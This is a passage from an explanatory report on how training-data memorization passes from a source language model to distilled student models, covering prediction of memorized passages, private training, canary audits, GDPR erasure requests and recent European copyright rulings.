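Borkar and colleagues tested whether a builder could identify the passages a student would memorize before training it. They started with the 706 passages that a probability-distilled student had memorized. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these from passages the student had not memorized, using a simple statistical method called logistic regression. One version used two measurements:

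- Compressibility is the size of the passage in bytes after the file-compression program zlib has shrunk it.
- The source's perplexity measures how uncertain the source is about the passage's words. A perplexity of 1 means that the source was certain of every token, and 10 means that it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

On passages held back for testing, this classifier found every memorized passage in all 100 trials, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorized. A version with two more measurements, both requiring a baseline model, did no better, and compressibility had by far the most weight in it. This larger version also found every memorized passage for OLMo 2 and Qwen3 students, and 96.9% of them for a Pythia student trained on Wikipedia text.

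The test sets contained three non-memorized passages for each memorized one, whereas the full dataset had about 1,400. The classifier wrongly flagged about one in 500 non-memorized passages, so on the full million passages it would flag roughly 2,000 of them along with the 706 memorized ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged passages would be memorized, but a builder could delete all 2,700 and lose less than 0.3% of the data.

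Borkar and colleagues then removed the 706 passages from the distillation data and trained another student, which memorized four passages, 99.4% fewer. They removed the passages the first student had actually memorized rather than those the classifier picked, so the result shows what perfect prediction would achieve. The classifier would probably come close, but they did not report that test.

This experiment used the same source as before, trained on all one million passages. Filtering by the builder can therefore work very well even when the source has no safeguards, which counts against the claim that safeguards on the source always matter more.

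An outside builder can't copy the method directly, though. The researchers had the source's training data, so they could measure each original passage and delete it. An outsider doesn't know which answers contain original text, and a text-only interface doesn't return the probabilities needed to calculate the source's perplexity. The method also works best on repetitive text, and most of the 706 passages were repetitive. It is less suited to a single phone number, which barely changes how well a paragraph compresses.

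A builder without access to the source's data could adapt the second half of the experiment by training a trial student on the answers, sending it the same prompts, deleting every answer it reproduces word for word, and training the final student on the rest. This needs two training runs and also deletes harmless text. The final student still needs testing, because the first student in the experiment had not memorized the four passages.

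### Prompts and training settings

The builder's prompts affect which memorized text the source writes. For example, a prompt for a complaint letter can include an invented customer's name and address, so the source doesn't need to fill them in from memory. None of the experiments described here measured how much this helps. Builders should also remove real people's details from their prompts, since the answers may repeat them.

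A builder with access to the source's probabilities can reduce copying through the choice of loss function. Training the student to match those probabilities passed on fewer of the hard passages than training on text did, and reverse KL had the lowest memorization rate in Singh's experiment. Borkar and colleagues also found that students memorized less at higher temperatures, but Jagielski and colleagues found that higher temperatures made records easier to detect through membership inference. One possible reason is that flatter probabilities push the student less toward reciting exact words but give it more information about unlikely tokens, which can carry faint traces of a record. A builder may therefore have to choose between reducing memorization and making records harder to detect.

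A builder who has only text can still make fewer passes over the data. Borkar and colleagues used four passes for their Pythia students, and cutting these to one would have much the same effect as removing three of every four copies.

The builder can also leave some tokens out of the loss, as Zhao and colleagues did when training source models. If training skips each token with probability 1/4, it includes all eight tokens of a phone number only 10% of the time (0.75⁸). Repetition weakens this protection unless training skips the same tokens in each copy.

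### Whose records a private student protects

Training the student with differential privacy protects the records the builder trains it on. *DP-OPD* is designed for a company that wants to train a small model on its own confidential text with help from a larger source model. At each update, the program takes a batch of private records and prompts the student with part of each one. In half of the updates, the student writes the continuation, and in the others the program uses the record's own text. The source gives its probabilities for each token of the continuation, and the student learns to match them through differentially private training.

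DP-OPD's student had 82 million parameters and its source had 774 million. At ε = 2, the student's perplexity was 41.68 on restaurant and shop reviews and 30.63 on patent abstracts. DistilDP, which trains the source privately, scored 44.15 and 32.43, so DP-OPD's student predicted the text slightly better.

DP-OPD's guarantee compares two training runs that use the same source and differ in one of the company's records. If the source has memorized a patient's file from other data, that memorized file is present in both runs, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much of it reaches the student. The method assumes that the source is public or that its developer trained it without the company's data.

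The guarantee also covers only what the finished student reveals. *DP-OPD* treats the source's calculations as internal, but if the source runs on another company's servers, that company receives the private prompts. Adding noise to the student's training doesn't prevent this.

A builder could use the same kind of training with the collected answers as the protected records. This would limit the effect of any one answer, whatever it contained. Let P₀ be the chance that the student recites a phone number when no answer contains it, and Pₖ the chance when k answers do. Applying the definition once for each answer gives

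Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × P₀ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Suppose ε = 2, P₀ is one in a billion, and δ is one divided by the number of answers, or one in 16 million.

| Answers containing the number | Highest chance of recitation the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in 100 million |
| 4 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 8 | 10% |
| 12 | no limit |

Noise therefore works best when the builder also removes repeated details. It gives no useful limit on hidden traces of a record, which can be spread over all 16 million answers, and it makes the student less capable, as it did with VaultGemma.

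### Auditing the finished student

The most informative audit requires help from the source's developer. Before training the source, the developer adds canaries to its data, such as 100 invented customers with invented phone numbers. After distillation, the auditor gives the student each customer's name and ranks the true number against 9,999 others in the same format. If nothing has passed from source to student, about one of the 100 true numbers will land in the top 1% by luck. The chance of ten or more landing there by luck is less than one in ten million.

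The canaries should resemble the records at risk. Random strings left almost no trace in Meeus and colleagues' experiment, so an audit that used only them would make the student look safer than it is.

Without the developer's help, the builder can add canaries (invented numbers) to the collected answers and train a test student on them. Putting one number in a single answer, another in four answers and a third in 16 would show how many copies the student needs before it recites a number. This measures only what the student retains, not what the source memorized or emitted.

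To rule out other origins for a detail, the auditor can check whether a comparison model trained without the source's answers also outputs it.

Lu and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters. Their comparison with reference models had an average AUC of 0.875, while the best existing test on each student averaged 0.614. An auditor who relied on the usual tests would have concluded that these students leaked little. For each token, the comparison used the highest probability from any reference model, because a student can exceed the average through ordinary variation between models. The best existing test reached 0.826 when applied to text the student had newly written.

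Anyone can also search for a record they already know. The auditor should ask the student for it many times and in several ways, since the student may produce it only occasionally, and should check for paraphrases as well as exact copies. Testing only the source isn't enough. In an early trial by Borkar and colleagues, the student memorized 92 passages that neither the source nor the baseline had memorized. Their students also varied with the random training seed, so each retrained student needs its own audit.

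A student that reproduces none of 100 canaries may still leak. If each canary had a 3% chance of getting through, an audit of 100 would find none about 5% of the time. At that rate, a source trained on 100,000 similar records could have passed 3,000 of them to the student. A search for known records covers only those records, which will rarely include everyone in the source's training data. A clean result also applies only to the model as tested, because later fine-tuning can revive details it no longer gives out.

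### Following one deletion request

Suppose a chatbot gives out a woman's unlisted phone number, and she asks its developer to delete the number. By then, another company has trained a student model on the chatbot's answers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to erasure in many circumstances.

The developer can delete the web page with her number from its training data, but the source has already learned the number. The developer can still filter the number out of the source's answers, try to make the source unlearn it, or train the next version without the page. Any of these that works will protect students trained on later answers. The existing student doesn't use the source to answer questions, so changes to the source won't affect it.

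The woman therefore needs to make a second request, to the student's builder, and she may not know that the builder exists. The GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that kept its logs could search them for her number and find the accounts that received it. If it had deleted the logs to protect its customers' privacy, it could not find those accounts. Even with the logs, it may not be able to identify a distiller who used fraudulent accounts.

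Once the request reaches the builder, finding the number in the stored answers is easy. The builder also has to search the filtered versions of the dataset and any backups. If the builder discarded the answers after training, the only way to check is to query the student.

Deleting stored answers that contain sensitive data doesn't change the student's weights. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the student without those answers, which usually takes much less compute than retraining the source. Unlearning takes even less, but it may only hide the data. After either method, the builder should test the new student for other people's details, because removing some memorized items can expose others.

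If the builder has published the student's weights, people who downloaded the old version can keep using it, and some may have trained further students on its answers. The woman's request would have to reach each of them separately.

### What regulators and courts have decided

The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion affects whether the woman has rights over the student itself. If users can get her number by asking the student, the student fails the opinion's test for an anonymous model.

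The opinion sets no specific rule for distilled models, but under it a company that deploys another developer's model should assess whether that developer processed personal data unlawfully. A builder who uses only another model's answers is in a somewhat different position, and the opinion doesn't make clear how far that duty would extend to them. The opinion is guidance for national regulators, so courts can reach a different view.

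The Munich Regional Court in Germany applied a similar idea to copyright in November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court found that the memorized lyrics were a reproduction inside the model, in addition to the copies in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The judges didn't know exactly what training data OpenAI had used. They relied on comparing the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos".

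The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the model only strings together likely words. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* adds that the judges considered it irrelevant that the model stores lyrics as probability values. The court accepted that a legal exception for text and data mining covers assembling a training set, but held that it doesn't cover reproductions in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its related revenue and pay damages, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

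The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, reported on July 31 that the appeal was still under way. On the same day, the regional court ruled largely in GEMA's favor against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs, but that judgment isn't final either.

The Munich ruling concerned OpenAI's own models and didn't decide whether a student trained on ChatGPT's answers would infringe. The court's reasoning depended on what the model could reproduce, so it seems to apply to a student that outputs the same lyrics when asked for a chorus. Copying from a copy is normally still copying, even if the builder never had the original lyrics.

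Lemley and Cooper contrast the Munich ruling with a British one, also from 2025, that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect them to rule that it is one only if the work is easy to extract.

Under that test, a source and its student could be treated differently. The student may have retained none of a novel that its source can reproduce. Or the source's filter may prevent users from getting the novel, while a student without the filter outputs it for anyone who asks. Lemley and Cooper also point out that if a model is a copy, downloading its weights makes another one. A builder who published such a student could therefore expose people who download it to claims as well, although some of these copies might count as fair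 use in the United States.

The Munich judges noted that the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify some of these questions in *Like Company v Google*, a case from Hungary, but it may not do so. On November 3, 2026, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser called the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. According to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), he found that Gemini's use of publishers' articles to answer queries may infringe copyright. This finding concerns articles the chatbot looks up when it answers, not text it memorized in training.

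The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists this case as still under deliberation. If the judges agree that the questions about training are inadmissible, they won't decide whether memorized text makes a source model or its students a copy.
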